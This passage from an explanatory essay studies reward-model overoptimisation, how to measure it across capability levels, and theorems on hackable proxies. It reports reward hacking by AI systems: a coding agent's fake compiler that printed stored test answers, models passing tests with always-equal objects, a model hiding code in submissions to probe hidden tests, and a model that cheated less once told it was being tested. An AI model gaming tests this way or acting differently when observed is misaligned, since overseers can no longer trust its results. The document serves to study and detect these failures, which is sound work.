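Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Best-of-100 already reaches 1.18, and best-of-60,000 is still at 1.16. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Best-of-n overoptimises slowly because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, however, Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows in proportion to the steps and a long run can go past the peak.

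Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and gold scores are also normal, then outputs whose proxy score is x above average have a gold score that is above average by

x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never turns down. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn they observed to what Manheim and Garrabrant call the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation reaches outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, a developer can't work out where the gold score will peak from the proxy's error on ordinary outputs.

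The best-of-n formula passed an unusually good test. The researchers chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted gold scores up to n = 60,000. This is a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, because d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker because the researchers chose it after seeing the data. That formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

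These curves describe the gap between two reward models, and the gold model also makes mistakes. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about tornadoes with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any overoptimisation caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

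### How much optimisation the data can support

More comparisons led to higher gold scores in the 2022 experiments, but α and β followed no clean pattern as the data grew. Below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a simple law. If developers train the proxy on M comparisons and let the policy move up to K nats from its starting point, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

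√min(log M, K)

The law comes from a simplified model in which every possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. The starting policy knows nothing about the scores, while the optimised policy can use the comparisons. Its gain is then at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

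The proof derives one limit from the divergence and another from the data. Answers far above average are rare under the starting policy, and making them common increases the divergence from it. By a standard inequality, a policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others, so picking one of those others brings no expected gain. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The highest of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. This gives the second term except for the 1, which is a small allowance for prompts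 with no relevant answer.

A policy can come close to this bound. With 300,000 comparisons, developers could compare every pair among 774 answers and rank them completely. In general, the gain from such a ranking has the same form as the bound, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). For large M, the gain is smaller than the bound by a factor of at most about √2.

Optimisation beyond about log(pM) nats therefore can't increase the gain and risks overoptimisation. If p is ignored, doubling the usable K requires squaring M, so a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need 100 million to raise the gain by only 41 per cent. The theorem can't be used to predict how far the gold score falls if optimisation continues past this limit, so it complements the 2022 formulas.

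To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For proxies with 0.6 billion parameters and noise-free labels, the candidate laws fitted as follows:

| Gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
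| M | 0.571 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, both of which grow very slowly. For proxies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, √(log M) fit better than log M by a statistically significant margin. With realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, the fits were slightly worse, and for the smallest proxies log M fit very slightly better.

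The larger datasets also contained more prompts and gave the proxy more training updates. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, and training made one pass through the data in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and gave one update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and gave 500 updates. The variety of prompts may well have mattered, but the extra updates probably weren't the main cause of the improvement. Gao and colleagues found that training on the same comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while using four times as many new comparisons raised it substantially.

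In these experiments, the researchers reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers in favour of those with high proxy scores, as a stand-in for training a policy with reinforcement learning. Reweighting can't move the policy more than about 9 nats (log 8,192) from where it started, or produce an answer that the starting policy didn't write. It is unknown whether the law holds for policies that have moved much further.

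### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result

Optimising a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to choose one by its accuracy on a benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics and coding.

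That figure depends on the policy that wrote the sixteen answers. The researchers also tried stronger policies, but those got so many answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less and the results gave too little signal, so they used a weaker policy. The 0.87 is good evidence for policies of about that strength, but it doesn't show how well the benchmark would predict results for stronger ones.

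They then trained the same policy with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks used for the PPO results. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tasks, so the last two columns aren't comparable with each other.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Result of best-of-16 | Result of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weak ones, same lineage as the policy | 6 to 42 | 21 to 50 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
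| 9 stronger ones, same lineage | 50 to 69 | 48 to 54 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 2 of the same lineage, trained on different prompts | 66 to 67 | 49 to 50 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| 3 of a different lineage | 69 to 73 | 55 to 56 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

A reward model and a policy share a lineage if developers built both from the same fine-tuned model or its descendants. Among reward models from the policy's lineage, PPO results levelled off once the benchmark score reached about 50. The three reward models from a different lineage had the highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-16, but training against them hardly improved the policy. Training against the top scorer (72.9 on the benchmark) left the policy at 54.5, while training against a reward model that scored 49.8 brought it to 60.2. Without the three weak reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72, mainly because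 of the difference in lineage.

All 17 runs started from one policy, so the size of the lineage effect may not be typical. The PPO figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which a developer without gold scores couldn't identify.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why a reward model can be good for best-of-n and poor for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between scores. It makes outputs more likely when they score above the policy's average, so if all of a policy's outputs get nearly the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if their order is exactly right.

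The relevant quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores across a policy's outputs for a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time in their bound is ten times longer.

To test this, they squeezed their gold reward model's scores closer together without changing the order. A policy trained on the squeezed scores improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that ordered only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with the gain in gold score was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs. Including the perfectly accurate but artificially squeezed model makes accuracy look like a worse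 predictor than it normally would. These results also cover only the speed of improvement early in training. With longer training on a proxy, the gold score levelled off sooner than with training on the gold reward, and it sometimes fell.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that clearly separates one policy's outputs may give nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models, no reward model was best for every language model. A developer therefore can't assume that the best reward model for an older policy will also be best for its successor.

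A reward model can also be accurate while reaching right verdicts for bad reasons. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. The two models scored within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers then trained the same policy against each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

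On one benchmark, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. In one example, a reward model prefers a kind reply to a clinical one because the kind reply has bullet points. The verdict counts as correct on the benchmark, but a policy trained on many verdicts like it will learn to add bullet points.

The reward models' ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' results after training. When Lai and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. But they compared only a handful of reward models, mostly versions of Qwen3, whose accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from 73 to 76 per cent. A range that narrow would hide most of any real relationship. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward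 models' reasons matched them. The collapse under RRM-32B is more convincing evidence than the exact correlations.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models' scores on a benchmark of individual users' preferences had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. These correlations are based on six reward models, too few to distinguish either from zero.

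Accuracy is still worth measuring, because the least accurate reward model in the *RewardBench 2* experiments lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. The 2022 experiments also gave weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data. But those reward models belonged to one family and learned from one source of labels. A benchmark is useful for rejecting bad reward models but much less useful for choosing among decent ones, and developers can't use it to decide when to stop training.

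### What to measure

A developer should measure the gold score at intervals from the starting policy to some way past the planned stopping point. The proxy score doesn't show when the gold score peaks. It kept rising after the gold score had started to fall in the 2022 experiments, and while the policy collapsed in the RRM-32B run.

The test should use the same optimiser that the developer will use in the real training run. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but then peaked at a higher gold score. A best-of-n curve is much easier to produce, but it would have misplaced the peak. The optimiser's settings also matter. In the same experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so it did little more than stopping training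 early would have done. The researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on their other settings.

Some developers collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model during the run, and the test should then include the retraining. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal stages with a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula applies to each stage of length d/k. Adding up the stages gives

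R = d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

Retraining thus adds βd·log k to the gold score. This assumes that every new reward model has the same α and β and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The formula must fail for very short stages, because otherwise a developer could raise the gold score without limit by retraining more often.

For best-of-n, a developer can space the measurements by multiplying n by four each time, as in 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. After the first step, each step adds between 1.2 and 1.4 nats of divergence. Locating the peak can take many labels. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score falls by only 0.09 standard deviations between best-of-1,400 and best-of-60,000. To detect that fall four times out of five, a developer would need about 2,000 independent labels at each point, assuming the gold scores still have a standard deviation of 1. Using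 the same prompts at both points would reduce that number. Detecting a much steeper fall, like the collapse under RRM-32B, would take far fewer labels.

If the developer picks the checkpoint with the highest measured gold score, some of that checkpoint's lead will be luck, so the developer needs to score it again on fresh labels before anyone relies on the result. The peak is also specific to the starting policy. Apart from a brief comparison with a larger policy, the 2022 curves all come from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model.

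## Repeating the measurement at rising levels of capability

To find out whether a proxy will work for a stronger policy, a developer can measure proxy and gold scores for policies of increasing capability, fit the relationship between the scores on the weaker policies, and use it to predict the strongest policy's gold score. This is the most direct test available because the developer makes the same kind of forecast that a future model will require, but at a capability level where experts can still check the result.

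### How to run the test

Suppose a developer has five policies of increasing capability. The developer trains each one against the same proxy with the same optimiser, sets the strongest aside, and has experts label outputs from the other four. The regression from Prentice's test then needs only one change, with capability C replacing the indicator for the new policy:

log-odds(good) = a + b·S + g·C + h·S·C

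If g and h are both zero, a score means the same thing at every capability level. If either is nonzero but the drift is steady, the developer can allow for it in the forecast.

Suppose that high-scored outputs are good 84, 82, 80 and 78 per cent of the time at the four lower levels, and that low-scored outputs are good 20 per cent of the time at every level. Extending the trend in a straight line gives 76 per cent for high-scored outputs at the fifth level. If the fourth policy scores high on 80 per cent of prompts and the fifth on 90 per cent, the developer forecasts that the overall share of good outputs will rise from 66 to 70 per cent. The developer records this forecast before anyone labels the fifth policy's outputs. If experts then find that only 61 per cent of 400 outputs are good, the forecast has failed, since sampling error in that many labels rarely exceeds 5 points.

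The developer should decide in advance what counts as failure. The most serious failure is getting the direction wrong, as here, because a developer who trusted the forecast would have released a worse policy. A result of 67 per cent would have been consistent with the forecast. Checking high-scored and low-scored outputs separately also helps, since errors in the two groups can cancel in the average.

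The strongest policy, which is held out, should exceed the others in capability by at least as much as the future model will exceed it. If it is only slightly stronger than the rest, the test is easy to pass. With five levels, the developer can also forecast the measurement at the fourth level from the first three, which gives a second check from less data.

Evaluators can make a policy more capable by using a larger model, training it longer, letting it search more, or giving it finer control over its actions or better information. The measure of capability must not depend on the proxy, or a policy that exploits the proxy will look more capable than it is.

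### Nine proxies in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early version of this test, without the forecast. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks and used reinforcement learning to train neural networks on these proxies. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. Because the tasks were simulated, the researchers could compute the true reward directly.

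| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Measures average speed instead of journey time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Abrupt fall |
| COVID policy | Penalises health costs too little | No fall |
| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Abrupt fall |
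| Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
| Atari game | Adds a penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Insulin dosing | Measures health risk instead of cost | Gradual fall |

Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward, and in four cases the fall was abrupt. Whether the insulin case counts as a fall depends on how the true outcome is defined. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. A patient who cared mainly about health would still have preferred it.

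In the best-known case, the proxy is average speed. Cars on a slip road try to join a highway. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and the policy sets the acceleration of the rest based on the positions and speeds of nearby cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but average journey time also rose because the stopped cars made no progress.

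Average speed and average journey time can rise together. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the slip road. If the two merge, the highway cars travel at 22 metres per second and the merging cars at 20, for an average of 21.8. If the two stop instead, the highway cars travel at 25, and the average over all twenty cars is 22.5. But if the stopped cars need ten minutes to get through, the average journey time over one kilometre rises from 46 seconds to 96. A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, while every extra second of waiting adds to the average journey time.

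Stopping a car takes little skill, so it is unclear why only the larger networks adopted this strategy. But a developer who tested only small networks would have seen average speed and journey time improve together.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were simply bad measures. They calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward across 30 runs of each policy, both early in training and at the policy's highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive at both points, though lower at the second. The exception was average speed on the merging highway, where the correlation was negative. Checking the correlation might therefore have warned of this failure, the most famous one, but it would have missed others.

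### More than one kind of capability

For three of the tasks, the researchers also varied something other than network size. In the Atari game, they trained for longer, and true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. The proxy seems to be the one that gave smooth movement too little weight. True reward had not fallen under that proxy as networks grew, so a developer who varied only network size would have approved it.

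In the traffic simulation, the researchers let the policy choose its acceleration in finer steps. The proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the COVID simulation, they gave the policy better information by raising the rate of random testing. The proxy reward again stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly, so tracking the proxy alone would not have revealed the decline in either simulation.

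### Trying to detect the change

Pan and colleagues then asked whether a detector could identify a harmful policy without access to the true reward. The detector compares the actions of an unfamiliar policy with those of a trusted policy in the same situations. The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized network whose behaviour people have found acceptable. A larger difference makes the unfamiliar policy more suspect.

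The researchers tried three detectors on 74 policies from five combinations of task and proxy. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The two detectors based on the average difference in actions scored 53 and 55 per cent on the policies trained on average speed, and 45 and 60 per cent on the COVID policies. The detector based on the range of differences did better on both (71 and 88 per cent) but scored only 57 per cent on the proxy that measured speed near the merge. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one combination, and a developer could not know beforehand which one to use.

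These figures are imprecise because the COVID set had only six harmful and seven acceptable policies, which gives 42 pairs to rank. The researchers had also dropped the ambiguous policies, which made the task easier than a real one. More fundamentally, distance from the trusted policy can't alone separate an improvement from an exploit, because a better policy also acts differently from the trusted one.

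### Cases where stronger policies did no worse

In their 2022 experiments on overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues briefly compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using a proxy with 12 million parameters. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimise faster, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting policy as the smaller one's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The larger policy's gold score started higher and rose less. They saw a similar pattern with a proxy of 3 billion parameters.

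In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) later tested larger policies, training language models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A cheap language model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of things a good answer to that question should contain. At regular intervals, the researchers took the items for which a policy had just begun to get credit and calculated the share that three stronger judges all rejected. This share began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points during training at all three model sizes.

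Replacing the judge made a much bigger difference than replacing the policy. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent and didn't trend upwards. The three reference judges can also be wrong, but a separate medical benchmark gave similar results. On that benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge also peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

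*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature alone. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required. The gap between the two pass rates measures how far the visible tests overrate a program. More capable models, as measured by the general multiple-choice exam MMLU, had smaller gaps, but no model's gap reached zero.

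Only some of these gaps are due to hacking. In one run, the agent wrote a 2,900-line fake compiler that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure had already found a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but discarded it because the fake had a higher visible score. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the gap reflected ordinary incompetence that the visible tests didn't catch: an agent built each database feature separately, and the features failed in combination.

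Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, so the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is close to 100 per cent minus the hidden pass rate. This gap shrinks as models improve because stronger models write better programs. The result is reassuring for anyone using the visible tests to judge a stronger model on the same tasks. It is much less informative about what would happen if developers trained that model to pass those tests.

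### Why the results differ

Another coding experiment found the opposite trend. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that left three loopholes. One let a model pass every comparison with the right answer by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. An output counted as a hack if it scored at least 80 per cent on the incomplete tests and at most 10 per cent on the complete ones. After training, the hack rate was 8 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 per cent for one with 7 billion and 65 per cent for one with 14 billion.

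| Experiment | Policies compared | Typical failure | As capability rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Small networks, up to 10,000-fold range in size | A new strategy, such as stopping cars | True reward fell for 5 of 9 proxies |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion parameters | Answers that the reward model overrates | Gap almost unchanged |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion parameters | Answers that only partly meet a checklist item | Almost unchanged |
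| Beigi and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | Code that tricks the tests | Hacking rose sharply |
| Zhao and colleagues | Released models, not trained on the tests | Features that don't work together | Gap shrank |

The most plausible explanation is that some exploits take more skill than others. Any competent language model can write an answer that mentions half of what a checklist item asks for, so a 7-billion-parameter policy exploits a careless judge as effectively as a 32-billion-parameter policy does. Fooling a test suite with a special object requires some knowledge of how the tests run, which the smallest model may have lacked. If so, testing weak policies will reveal a proxy's weaknesses when they are easy to exploit, but a proxy with only difficult exploits will look sound until a policy is able to use them.

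The results also depend on how, and how much, the proxy is optimised. The first four experiments optimised policies against the proxy, while the agents in *SpecBench* only searched for a program that passed the tests. Searching for longer did not reliably close the gap in *SpecBench*, and in several settings widened it. Gao and colleagues compared their two policies at equal divergence, so a developer who trained a stronger policy for longer, or towards a higher score, could find more overoptimisation than they did.

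The range of model sizes explains less, because hacking increased sixfold between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, a roughly fivefold difference in size. The policies in the 2022 comparison also differ in size by a factor of five, and those in the checklist experiment by about the same, though Pan and colleagues covered a far wider range.

Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable, moving from exploiting surface features such as length to tampering with tests and logs. These experiments support this claim for some proxies, but not in general.

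The three hack rates also allow a small test of the forecasting method. A straight line through the first two rates, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts 66 per cent at 14 billion parameters, close to the measured 65. Fitting the line to log-odds instead predicts 73 per cent. Two points can't show which line is the better choice, so the close match is partly luck. The models may also differ in training method as well as size, because the 7-billion result matches figures given elsewhere for a base model, while the main 14-billion model had been instruction-tuned. A developer who had tested only the smallest model would have measured a hack rate of 8 per cent and had no trend to extrapolate.

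### Hacking rates across released models

Successive commercial models are hard to use as a series of capability levels because their developers also change the data, the training methods and the effort put into preventing cheating, and the published rates come from different tests.

The same model can cheat far more often on one test than on another. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, suggests the difference may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks were also harder.

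METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model used code concealed in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's capability depended heavily on how it counted runs with cheating, which shows why the measure of capability needs to be independent of the proxy.

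By December 2026, some of the most capable models had very low cheating rates. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in a test by the safety company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of 62.8 per cent. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The result suggests that more capable models need not cheat more if developers train them not to, although the test can't separate the effect of this training from other differences between the companies' models.

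However, a low rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that left a tempting shortcut open. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs, and in 53 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.2, the same line reduced the rate from 34 to 7 per cent. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, an improvement that a developer measures between two generations could be partly due to the newer model being better at recognising tests.

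### Harder tasks as well as stronger policies

Developers usually give stronger models harder work, so a proxy also has to stay accurate as tasks get harder. To test this in the same way, a developer trains a reward model on easy problems, uses it to score answers to hard problems whose solutions are known but withheld, and checks whether its accuracy on the easy problems predicted its accuracy on the hard ones. Ideally the stronger policies produce the answers to the hard problems, since weak policies may make only obvious mistakes.

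*SpecBench* gives some evidence on the effect of task difficulty, though its proxy is a set of tests rather than a learned reward model. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks that take under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points among those that take more than 25,000. Zhao and colleagues fitted a trend to the worst tenth of runs and found that the gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so the trend is a poor predictor for any single task.

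Another attempt to improve the proxy added visible tests that combined features. This cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on a C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. A fix that works for one kind of difficult task therefore needs a separate check on the next kind.

### How soon a tested range goes out of date

All these measurements take time, and models improve while developers collect them. METR tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

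At that pace, horizons grow by a factor of 3.2 in six months and about 10 in a year. If a developer spent six months validating a proxy on models with horizons of up to 27 hours, newer models would have horizons of about 86 hours by the time the work was finished. Holding out a policy with twice the horizon of the others would test a forecast over only 3.6 months of progress. To test a forecast a year ahead, the held-out policy would need about ten times the horizon of the others.

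The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to include the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analysis could not rule out a bias in the doubling time from using more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

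Progress on real work may be slower than METR's trend implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The validation of a proxy for messy research work, rather than self-contained software tasks, may therefore last longer than the METR trend implies.

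### Thresholds above the last level tested

Even if a forecast succeeds at every level tested, the proxy could still fail suddenly at the next. Training favours whichever strategy scores highest, so an exploit that scores slightly less than honest work may not appear in the data. Suppose honest work scores 50 at first and gains 4 points with each level of capability, and its true quality equals its score. An exploit scores 30 at first and gains 8 points per level, but its true quality is always 10.

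| Capability level | Score of honest work | Score of exploit | Score the policy gets | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 58 | 46 | 58 | 58 |
| 4 | 66 | 62 | 66 | 66 |
| 6 | 74 | 78 | 78 | 10 |

Up to level 4, the proxy score matches true quality exactly. A line through those results predicts that both will be 74 at level 6. The actual score is only 4 points higher than predicted, but true quality is 64 points lower. More labels at levels 0 to 4 would not help, because the policies there never use the exploit. Policies switch to the exploit at level 5, where both strategies get the same proxy score, so the score does not jump.

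A developer could learn more by measuring the exploit directly. In this example, a policy trained or instructed to cheat would score 30, 46 and 62 at levels 0, 2 and 4, and extending a line through those scores would correctly place the changeover at level 5. This method works only for exploits that someone has thought of, or that a weaker policy can find when asked to look.

Another approach is to look for signs that a model understands an exploit before it uses it. At intervals while training their 14-billion-parameter model, Beigi and colleagues showed it programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones, and asked whether each program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how. The model began to give clear answers to all three questions about 40 training steps before it started cheating regularly. Some checkpoints cheated less than 5 per cent of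 the time but did well on these questions, and 20 steps later their hack rate averaged 37 per cent.

The warning came from earlier in the same training run and doesn't seem to carry over from one model size to the next. Even at the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave clear answers to all three questions for only 10 per cent of the programs, compared with 62 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Questioning the small model would have given no more warning of the larger model's cheating than the small model's 8 per cent hack rate did.

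## What can be proved about a policy not yet tested

A proxy can pass every test on weaker policies and still fail on the next one, which may be the first to find an exploit worth using. A proof could in principle do better than an experiment because it covers every policy that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has trained yet. Some known proofs show that almost any imperfect proxy can be exploited by some policy. Others guarantee an improvement under certain conditions, and their value depends on whether a developer can check those conditions with data from weaker systems.

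### Proxies that no policy can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable over a set of policies if it ranks two of them in the opposite order from the true reward. If there is no such pair, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. A proxy is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if it is trivial, giving every policy the same score, or equivalent, putting all policies in the same order as the true reward.

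One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it has eight policies, and the proxy is unhackable over them. A policy with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the two counted rooms and loses at most one point by leaving the kitchen dirty, so the owner is never worse off. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning just the attic over cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

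Even the safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room only some of the time. Cleaning the attic on half the days has a proxy score and a true value of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen every day has a proxy score of 0 but a true value of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when a set of policies contains an open set, meaning that some policy's action probabilities can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Over such a set, every unhackable proxy is either trivial or equivalent to the true reward. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Unless two such sums always rise and fall together, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and an open set allows that change. Restricting the set to policies that score close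 to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because the smaller set also contains an open set.

A developer who only has to choose from a finite list of policies, such as the saved checkpoints of a training run, is in a better position. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects Skalse and colleagues' second theorem, which now says that for any true reward there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. Visit counts record how often each policy takes each action in each situation. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. That was not enough, because along a line a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a non-trivial proxy must order the policies exactly as the true reward does or exactly in reverse.

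These theorems assume little more than a finite number of situations and actions, so they have few assumptions that data from weak systems could test. A developer can check whether a proxy is unhackable over a finite list of policies by measuring the true reward of each one. But adding a stronger policy to the list can create a new reversal, as the part-time attic cleaner does.

A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since it counts reversals that no training run would encounter. The theorem rules out a proxy that is safe against every policy but does not settle whether a proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

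*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to agents that plan inside a learned simulation. A simulation that mispredicts the results of actions can also reverse the order of two policies. Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that a useful, safe simulation exists, even under the corrected condition.

### Low training error with a bad policy

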